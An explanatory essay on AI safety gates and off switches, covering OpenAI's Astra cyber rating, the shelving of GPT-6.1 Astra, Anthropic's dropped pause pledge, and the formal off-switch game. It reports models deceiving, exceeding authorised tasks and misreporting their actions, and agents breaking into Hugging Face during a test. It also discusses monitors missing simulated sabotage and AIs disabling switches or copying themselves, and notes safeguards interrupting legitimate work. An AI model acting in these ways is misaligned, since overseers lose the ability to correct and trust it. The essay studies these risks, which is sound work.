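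Even among models from the same period, the one trained with more computation may not be the more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, the weaker model it had released six months earlier. OpenAI publishes neither figure, so this is an estimate. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could make larger and faster gains by scaling up post-training than by enlarging the main training run. If Epoch is right, a cap set between the two models' training computation would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger GPT-5.

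This is less of a problem for a low threshold that only triggers a review. Both models very probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Sanders and Casar bills would require a review, so regulators would have looked at both. Epoch also expected GPT-5 to be an exception, with larger runs to follow. Computation still works as a coarse filter for choosing which models to examine, as long as someone keeps lowering the threshold.

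### Astra reaches Critical

Cybersecurity has been the hardest test so far of the developers' own gates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one as one that could open entirely new routes. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, about seven months after the first High rating, it confirmed Astra as its first Critical model.

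A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws revealed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page.

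The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it added safeguards. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, which is why OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to AFP, the general release began two days after the rating, so the gate delayed and restricted the release but did not stop it for long.

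These precautions have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and that flagged tasks will stop for customers who connect their own software to the model.

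It is hard to say how much the threshold contributed to OpenAI's more cautious approach. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that approach to both the early evidence about Astra and the breach of Hugging Face in July. The breach alone might have been enough to prompt the change.

It also exposed a gap in the gate. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and no model had that rating in July. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the requirement for High models applied, so the framework did not require safeguards at that stage. After further testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it was already using in its public products would have prevented the breach.

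### A model held back

Later in September OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

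Mint's account helps explain how a newer model could be worse in this respect. OpenAI had reduced what it calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that persists is more useful, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask permission. OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November, when it cited the model as an example of pacing releases to meet its safety standards.

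This is good evidence that a company will sometimes stop at its own gate when a launch is only weeks away. The gate was a standard for alignment, meaning how well a model acts on people's intentions, rather than one of the framework's capability thresholds. Under the 2025 framework, a risk had to be measurable, among other criteria, to qualify for a threshold. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards into a separate group for further research, without the same thresholds. The behaviour that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release was closer to this group than to the risks with thresholds. Outsiders have no published number against which to check OpenAI's decision to stop the model.

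### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause training, which it dropped on 24 February 2026, had never forced the company to stop. As quoted by PC Gamer, the promise was that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models outgrow the company's safety procedures.

Anthropic gives three reasons for dropping it. One is that its thresholds were ambiguous. The company had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous level would provide evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but the case was weak when its own staff could not tell whether a model had reached that level. Another is that governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of safety had made little progress.

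The last reason is that one company may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft, according to which the top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

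The security argument is the strongest of these, because a promise to pause until the company achieves something it cannot achieve alone could become a promise to stop indefinitely while competitors continue. The argument from ambiguity supports the change less well. A developer that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous has reason to be cautious about the next one, and Anthropic had responded to earlier doubts by adding safeguards.

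The old policy achieved some of its aims. Anthropic says that it pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Removing the promise may have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider safety commitments from any AI company worthless, and asks why other developers should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. By July the policy had reached version 3.4. A rival deciding whether to slow down has to consider that a developer can rewrite a gate it wrote itself.

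### Safety cases before training

After its summer incidents, OpenAI moved its gates earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed, so a badly designed task can reward cheating. OpenAI wants the documents to become full safety cases eventually, but calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

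According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A veto held by several people is harder to override than advice from a committee, but the reviewers all work for the company that wants the model.

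The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying only to a given context. Under that definition, a case for a sealed training environment does not cover an agent with access to a customer's accounts, so OpenAI would need a separate case for the agent.

By November OpenAI had put part of the plan into practice. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), staff must now link an approved safety case to every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This probably makes the gate harder to ignore than a written policy, because OpenAI's software checks each job for authorisation before the model produces any output.

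At the end of November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds that would extend the idea to its competitors. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had called for developers to agree on which improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, A News reports. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which makes it easier to catch. A gate based on monitoring would address some of the weaknesses of capability tests, since developers would have to show that they could detect bad behaviour after the tests were over.

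OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards would take some judgement. According to InfoCom, it also leaves open how they would be enforced and what role governments would play. InfoCom notes that Amodei had proposed legislation on the pace of frontier AI a few hours earlier. Until there is a law or binding agreement, each company still decides whether its own evidence is good enough.

### Why imperfect gates may still be worth having

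A gate can work without an exact measurement if the developer acts before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Both companies responded to uncertainty by adding protection. If the precaution turns out to be unnecessary, the developer has paid for filters and annoyed some customers, which is a small loss compared with releasing a model that can help someone make a weapon.

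The other defence is the low threshold that supporters of conditional pauses favour. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues for this on the grounds that no team of testers, however skilled, will get as much out of a model as the whole internet does after release. The margin also has to cover growth in capability while the developer prepares its safeguards. As a rough rule,

threshold = dangerous level ÷ (possible measurement error × growth during preparation).

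Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If horizons double every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build, the horizon will quadruple in that time. If tests might also understate the horizon by half, the threshold should be 160 ÷ (2 × 4), or 20 hours. Even that is above 16 hours, the longest horizon at which METR trusts its results.

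If the measurement error were as large as the spread in METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 24-fold, the threshold would fall to 1.7 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that level by August 2025, when METR estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A gate set that low would apply to almost every frontier model, and developers would press for exceptions. Better measurement would let regulators set the threshold closer to the real danger, making gates both safer and less restrictive.

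A company can add safeguards to its own models because it suspects they are dangerous, but Anthropic found that it could persuade few others on suspicion alone. Competitors and governments wanted clearer proof, which Anthropic still could not provide for biological weapons.

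## Why put the off switch first?

Better tests would show sooner and more exactly that a model is dangerous, but somebody would still have to stop it. The case for building the off switch before anything else starts from this point:

1. The test at a gate only measures a system. It does not change what the system can do.
2. Acting on a bad result requires the power to stop the system.
3. Building that power takes time, and a dangerous system may do its damage sooner than people could build it.
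4. Nobody knows in advance when the first bad result will arrive.
5. The power to stop therefore has to exist before the first result does, so it comes first.

An off switch is least needed at gates that come before something starts. For example, a company can respond to a worrying forecast by not starting a training run. The switch is needed much more once a system is running, which can be well before release, as in the Hugging Face breach.

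The claim about time comes down to a comparison. A stop prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time until the harm is done.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke in, according to Axios. Responders must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That would have left over 23 hours to carry out the pause, which is plenty for a company with a rehearsed procedure but could easily be too little for one that first had to find out which machines the agents were using and who was allowed to cut them off. OpenAI worked out this warning time afterwards, for a system it had overhauled because of the breach, so there may be less warning before the next incident.

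### Who makes this argument?

The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from people with quite different aims, and most of them claim less than its conclusion.

In his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, called the off switch "the first and most basic of all AI alignment ideas". He meant that it is the simplest idea. It comes first on his list of eight approaches, which also includes examining a network's internal workings and having AI systems debate each other, but he did not rank it above the others. He immediately raised the standard objection that a clever enough AI would disable the switch.

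Barnett and Scher come closer to arguing that the off switch should come first. They see too little political will for a halt now, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building the means to do so in advance. But in comparing strategies, they list "Not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of this approach. They also think the ability to shut down individual systems in an emergency is not enough without the capacity for a long halt.

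Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI laboratories already have ways to shut down their systems. He asked whether the law should require an off switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it. He said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" this (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). The word "eventually" suggests that he does not want the switch before everything else.

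The clearest statement about timing comes from Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act. He says in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". In the same announcement, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praises the bill's sponsors for acting before a crisis forces them to.

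### First in time, or first in importance?

Carson puts the switch first in time because it has to be ready before the model goes into use. This doesn't imply that a switch prevents more harm than any other safeguard and so deserves the most money and attention. Axios describes kill switches as a possible "last line of defense", meaning that people would use the switch after training, testing and monitoring had all failed to prevent the danger.

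The numbered argument supports installing an off switch first, even if it is used only as a last resort. It doesn't show that a switch does more good than research into making models behave well. Similarly, shipbuilders fit lifeboats before the first voyage, though the crew launches them only when the ship is sinking, and this doesn't mean that lifeboats matter more than a sound hull.

The tests at today's gates are far from reliable, so the off switch should not be neglected. Critics can object that anyone would need the switch only after the earlier safeguards had failed, and that the effort should have gone into those instead. But even with unreliable safeguards, the switch adds much less protection if it depends on the same monitors they use. If a model became dangerous because those monitors missed something, staff who rely on them may not know to press the switch.

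### Keeping choices open

Building a switch early also lets people postpone a decision until they know more. Clark made this point in The Interview podcast's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (June 2026), where he compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. He said Anthropic wanted to build the brake "so we in the world have an option". Society might, for example, keep the benefits for medical research but pause AI research while it absorbed the changes. According to the Western Standard, he also warned that AI could soon begin developing without human input.

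A simple example shows what such an option is worth. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $50 million if it is safe and cause $1 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 10%. Without a switch, the expected value of running it in millions of dollars is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55,

so nobody should run it. With a switch that prevents the harm 95% of the time, the expected value is

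0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 40.

The switch makes it reasonable to try the model and find out. The example leaves out the cost of the switch and of a stop. It also treats catastrophe as a sum of money, which works for a computer break-in but not for human extinction.

Barnett and Scher make a similar case for the capacity to halt AI development worldwide. They admit that a government could abuse this capacity for authoritarian ends, and they hope that careful design and enforcement by several countries would reduce the danger. They rate the other main risks of their preferred strategy as low, but they still rate the risk of bad values or institutions becoming permanent as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

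### Agreement between people who disagree

Another reason is political, since people can support a switch without agreeing on how likely AI is to turn against them. Barnett and Scher argue that their Off Switch would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, so even people who doubt that AI will have harmful goals of its own should want it.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have different views about AI's future. Nathaniel Moran, its Republican sponsor, thinks AI will keep advancing and should. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects the bill to help American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI fears that superintelligence could cause human extinction and calls for further work on that risk after this bill. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down.

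Even Trump fits the pattern to some extent. He called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", according to Rai in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*, but he likes the idea of a little gear that stops a robot.

These people agree less than they seem to, because they want to stop different things. Beall wants a way to stop developers' own agents, while Barnett and Scher want a way to stop the whole frontier of AI. They could all support a bill that covers individual models and then disagree completely about when to use the switch. Still, this much agreement is enough for a legislature to create an off switch, though not to ban superintelligence.

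### Five conditions for a switch to work

So far the argument has treated "the power to stop" as one thing that people either have or lack. In practice a switch works only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone with the authority to stop the system decides to do so.
3. The stop reaches everything that matters.
4. The AI does not prevent the stop.
5. People can bear the cost of stopping.

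If the conditions are independent, meaning that the success of one has no effect on the chances of the others, the probability that the switch works is the product of their separate probabilities:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If each of the switch's five parts independently has a 90% chance of working, the whole switch has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would fail in about two emergencies out of five, even though each part looks quite reliable.

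| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that the switch works |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 99.8% | 99% |

In the example of the $50 million model, a switch that works 59% of the time reduces the expected value from $40 million to $4 million, so the option is worth little more than leaving the model switched off. One weak condition is enough to make the switch unreliable. If four of the conditions hold 99% of the time and the fifth only 50%, the switch works 48% of the time, and further work on the four strong ones would barely help.

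If a capable system works against its own shutdown, the same abilities can threaten several of the conditions for shutdown at once. If it can deceive the monitors, it can probably also mislead the person who decides whether to shut it down. If it can break into other computers, it may also be able to put copies out of reach and interfere with the shutdown procedure. Engineers like to assume the conditions are independent, because they can then measure each part in a separate drill and multiply the results, but that assumption fails for such a system.

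Suppose nine emergencies in ten are ordinary faults, in which each condition holds 99% of the time. In the tenth, the AI works against its operators and each condition holds only 10% of the time. Averaged over all emergencies, each condition still holds about 90% of the time, so separate test results would look the same as before. The switch now works in 86% of emergencies, up from 59%, but nearly all of those successes are in ordinary faults. When the AI resists, the switch works in only one emergency in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

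These invented figures show how a company could deceive itself. If it practised only on ordinary faults, it would record a 95% success rate without knowing how the switch would perform in the case people fear most.

### Noticing and deciding

Some people would put detection before the off switch, because nobody presses a switch without a reason. Wiener's comparison with ataxia also supports this order. Anthropic seems to work in roughly this order, since Axios reports that the company focuses more on testing whether AI monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

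The results of those tests support the objection. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Even if it had always caught those 12, it would have detected only 50% of the attacks. With each of the other four conditions at 90%, a switch would then work in at most 33% of such cases. The attacks were artificial, so these figures don't estimate how often real sabotage would succeed. But METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

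Supporters of the switch can reply that warnings also come from outside. If a customer complains or the victim of a break-in calls, a working switch is useful even if every monitor failed, whereas staff with good monitors and no switch can only watch. This is a fair reply for faults that outsiders can see, but it doesn't help much with an AI that hides what it is doing until it is too late. Developers therefore need both the monitors and the switch before the system runs. The switch comes before the gates that rely on it, but there is no reason to put it before the monitors.

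Once someone has noticed a problem, someone has to decide whether to stop the activity. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps by making stopping the default, so a responder who is unsure must pause the activity. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove human hesitation in those cases but would also cause more unnecessary stops when the monitors are wrong.

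The company that decides whether to use the switch is likely to hesitate, because stopping would lose it money. The Indian Express (2026) asks who should control the switch and whether companies can be trusted to use it themselves. Clark's suggestion of outside verification answers only part of this, since an inspector can confirm that a switch works but not that the company would use it. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, has little faith in outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, and compares them to cult members reporting on their own cult. He would rather have regulators require companies to disclose their models' design, training data and testing. The investor David Sacks points out that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and doubts that their motives for proposing it are purely altruistic.

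### What the word "switch" hides

The word "switch" suggests that all five conditions already hold, as they do for an ordinary light switch. A light switch has one circuit and acts at once, anyone in the room may use it, and hardly anyone suffers when the light goes out. AI systems have no single plug to pull, so companies combine ways to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources that agents need, according to Axios.

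A legislator who pictures the off switch as a button may not realize that a law requiring one would also have to cover people, including who is on duty at night and whose orders they obey. The law would also have to define what "everything that matters" includes, because for a misbehaving invoice agent, the customer's payment account may matter more than the model itself. Models that anyone can download are a harder case. According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu has said that his bill as written would not affect them.

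None of this is a reason to do without a way to stop AI. But an inspector should ask how long a company's last full shutdown drill took and what was still running at the end, rather than whether the company has an off switch.

McGraw objects to a different kind of misleading language. He says companies describe their models in human terms, as though the models escape or lie, when any harm results from how people built and deployed them. In his view, the Hugging Face incident shows only that OpenAI's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agents, was "very badly engineered". If he is right, better engineering would make a switch more reliable, because the model would not be trying to defeat it. There is a case for having a switch whether or not he is right, since badly engineered machines also need to be stopped.

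### An AI cleverer than its operators

The most serious objection is that a switch would fail against a system far more intelligent than the people holding the switch. Aaronson presents this as the standard response to his first idea. The AI would know that people might turn it off and so prevent it from achieving its goals, so it would disable the switch if it could, or copy itself around the world over the internet. Whether an AI would have this motive is a question for the formal theory, and depends on the AI's goals and what it believes about its operators.

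In the same lecture, Aaronson introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky as the "prophet" of AI alignment, who has spent more than 20 years warning that AI could kill everyone. Barnett and Scher cite Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin*, among other works, for the argument that people would lose control of such systems.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks defenders "can definitely keep up for a while" but not forever, because they have to protect everything and an attacker needs only one weakness. Even a safeguard that withstands each independent attempt 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of withstanding 100 attempts.

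Aaronson proposed making the off switch harder to remove by building it into the AI as a hidden backdoor. Cryptographers had shown how to hide a backdoor in a simple neural network, so that a secret input makes the network behave in a way its trainer has chosen, and nobody can feasibly find the backdoor by examining the weights. In Aaronson's version, the secret input would shut the AI down. Even an AI that suspected the backdoor and could edit its own weights would not know how to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch. In 2022, nobody yet knew whether the method would work for deep networks, which have many layers. The operators would also have to get the secret input to every running copy and keep it secret from everyone else, including the AI.

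Yampolskiy's argument leaves room for switches on present systems, since he says any safety work seems worthwhile while development continues. But he rules out relying on a switch once superintelligence exists, and concludes that people should not build superintelligence. He would pause development until researchers can, for instance, explain and predict what such a system does, and the pause would be permanent if that proves impossible. His objection to switches for individual systems therefore becomes an argument for an off switch on development as a whole, which people would have to use before any system could resist it. He is not confident that this would work either. He regards legal limits on the size of training runs as largely "security theater", because a desktop computer might eventually be enough to train such a system.

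### The price of stopping

Even if nothing resists a shutdown, operators may be unable to afford one. Businesses that rely on a model lose it when it shuts down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about government shutdown orders. If a stop costs *C* and the harm it prevents would cost *L*, stopping makes sense when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. With $1 billion of harm at stake and a stop that costs $10 million, operators should act on an alarm that has more than a 1% chance of being real. Once customers depend on the model so heavily that a stop costs $200 million, that threshold rises to 20%.

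They would spend that wait gathering evidence, leaving less time before the harm. A switch that worked well when the model was new can become too disruptive to use in time, even though nobody has changed the switch itself. Developers can counter this by keeping a simpler system ready to take over, and by building in ways to slow a model down or suspend parts of it, so that acting early is less disruptive.

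The remaining danger is that the switch encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Beall sees this as an advantage. He says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". That is reasonable if the switch works. Suppose the chance that the $50 million model is dangerous rises from 10% to 15%. A developer who believes the switch works 95% of the time expects a gain of $35 million and runs the model. If the switch really works 59% of the time, the expected result is a loss of $19 million. Without a switch, the developer would have left the model off.

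## Would an AI leave its off switch alone?

A switch can also fail because the AI interferes with it. Engineers rarely have to consider this with other machines, since a lathe, for example, does nothing to stop people from turning it off. Some researchers expect advanced AI to be different, even if nobody builds it to value its own survival. Much of their work is mathematical, and in it an AI "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks actions that lead to the first when it could have had the second, whether or not it has feelings.

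### The instrumental argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most AI systems would have self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one they pursue because it helps with whatever else they are meant to do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known example: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses both to answer people who think an AI would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to.

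Suppose delivering coffee is worth 1 to a robot, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9. If disabling the switch removes that risk but carries a 1% chance of spilling the coffee, the expected value rises to 0.99, so the robot disables it. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi, because the robot can't do any of these things while it is off.

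Alexander Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. In an example from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Only the rooms lead to further choices. If each room contained three possible final states, there would be seven possible outcomes, including shutdown. If the agent's goal were equally likely to favour any of them, shutdown would be best for only one goal in seven. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

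### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to a system that meets three conditions, none of which a thermostat meets. The system has to choose its actions by predicting how they will affect a goal, know that people can switch it off, and have some way to prevent this that would help its goal more than harm it.

Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying on may help with one of a system's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. The coffee robot gains only 0.09 by disabling its switch, so it would leave the switch alone if disobeying its owner counted as a loss of 0.1.

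Thorstad's other objection is that a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would badly set back many of the goals an AI might have. To show that an AI would resist shutdown while causing such a catastrophe, the argument needs an AI whose goals the catastrophe would not ruin. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* identifies a similar gap in Turner's work. An agent that avoids shutdown has no reason to disempower all of humanity unless it thinks it must do so to stay on.

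These objections weaken the argument that AI will cause human extinction more than the argument for worrying about off switches. A company needs to be able to stop an agent long before it threatens humanity, and an agent that delays its shutdown by an hour can do a lot of damage in that time. Respect for people's wishes would help only if developers could reliably build it into an agent, and nobody has shown how to do that.

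### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues gave the opposite behaviour a name in 2015. In a definition quoted by *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an AI is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the usual incentives to resist. They set four criteria. A corrigible AI

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
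- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower version. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes this hard, since an object that does nothing would meet the others.

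An agent could also shut down when ordered to but leave subagents it started earlier still running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats the agent's decision to obey separately from whether the agent and all its subagents have stopped.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a reason an AI might have to keep its off switch working. They propose that an AI should try to do what a person values while being unsure what that is. It can then learn something useful from the person's decision to switch it off.

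Take the invoice agent again, with an invoice that may be fraudulent. Let *u* be the value to the company of paying it. The agent has three choices:

- **Act:** pay at once, bypassing the accountant. The expected value is E[*u*], the average of *u* over everything the agent considers possible.
- **Switch itself off:** the value is 0.
- **Defer:** propose the payment and wait. The accountant then either allows it or switches the agent off.

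If the accountant knows *u* and decides rationally, she allows the payment when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Deferring is therefore worth *u* or 0, whichever is larger, so its expected value is E[max(*u*, 0)]. If the agent decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[*u*], 0). Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* and never less than 0,

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

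Deferring is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Then

acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent gains 4 by deferring, because the accountant prevents an expected loss of 4. It has no reason to switch itself off, because that is worth 0.

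This works only because the accountant's decision depends on *u*. If a power cut stopped half of all payments at random, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to pay at once. Such an agent would have a reason to guard against power cuts but not against the accountant.

The agent's incentive to defer to a human shrinks as it becomes more confident that its plan is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) develops an example by Russell in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

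### When the person makes mistakes

Accountants make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, whether the invoice is genuine or not. She then allows a genuine one with probability 1 − *p* and a fraudulent one with probability *p*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.4 × 10 × *p* = 6 − 10*p*.

For this to be more than the 2 from acting, *p* must be below 0.4. In general, when gains and losses are the same size, the agent defers as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

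| Agent's confidence that *u* is +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Deferring is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by deferring to the accountant, and it loses by deferring if the accountant ever makes mistakes. It has no incentive to defer even if its certainty is misplaced. This is a serious limitation because a more capable AI will probably be more confident, often with good reason, and people most need the switch when that confidence is wrong.

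Sometimes the AI should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that an AI with a good model of what a person wants can serve that person better by not always following orders. However, an AI with a bad model can disobey just as readily.

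People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by giving the person a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*u*/*β*))

of allowing an action worth *u*, where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is 10, the accountant makes the wrong decision 27% of the time when 10 is at stake but only 0.7% of the time when 50 is. Deferring on our invoice is then worth about 3.3, so the agent still defers. At a *β* of 25 she errs just over 40% of the time, and the agent pays without asking.

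If the agent's beliefs about *u* form a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, they find that its incentive to defer equals

*σ*² × (how strongly the person's decisions respond to *u*) − |*μ*| × (how likely the person is to overrule the agent).

An AI's incentive to leave its off switch alone depends on what it gains from a person who can tell good actions from bad ones, and what it would lose if that person overruled it at random. More uncertainty increases the incentive, but developers cannot make an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions were worth proposing. This loss of usefulness is greater when the AI has more actions to choose from.

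The original game also assumes no penalty for asking. In the 99% row of the table, deferring gains only 0.1, so an agent that subtracted 0.2 for the accountant's time would not ask. In the game, the accountant is the agent's only source of information about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

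Neth adds that an AI might mishear the answer. In the second hotel example, suppose the assistant confuses "yes" and "no" with probability *e*. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*e*. If *e* is above about 1.2%, this is less than the 40 from booking at once, so the assistant would book without asking.

He also doubts that every AI would value the information. An AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Even an AI that maximises expected value might decline to learn if it is not certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, which can take an impractical amount of computation.

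*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) analyses the game without the bell curve and the formula for human error, which it criticises as unrealistic. The basic difficulty remains that deference depends on the AI having a low enough opinion of its own judgement.

### An AI with a mistake in its goal

So far the AI has been uncertain about what people value but has reasoned correctly about it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the system that represents those values.

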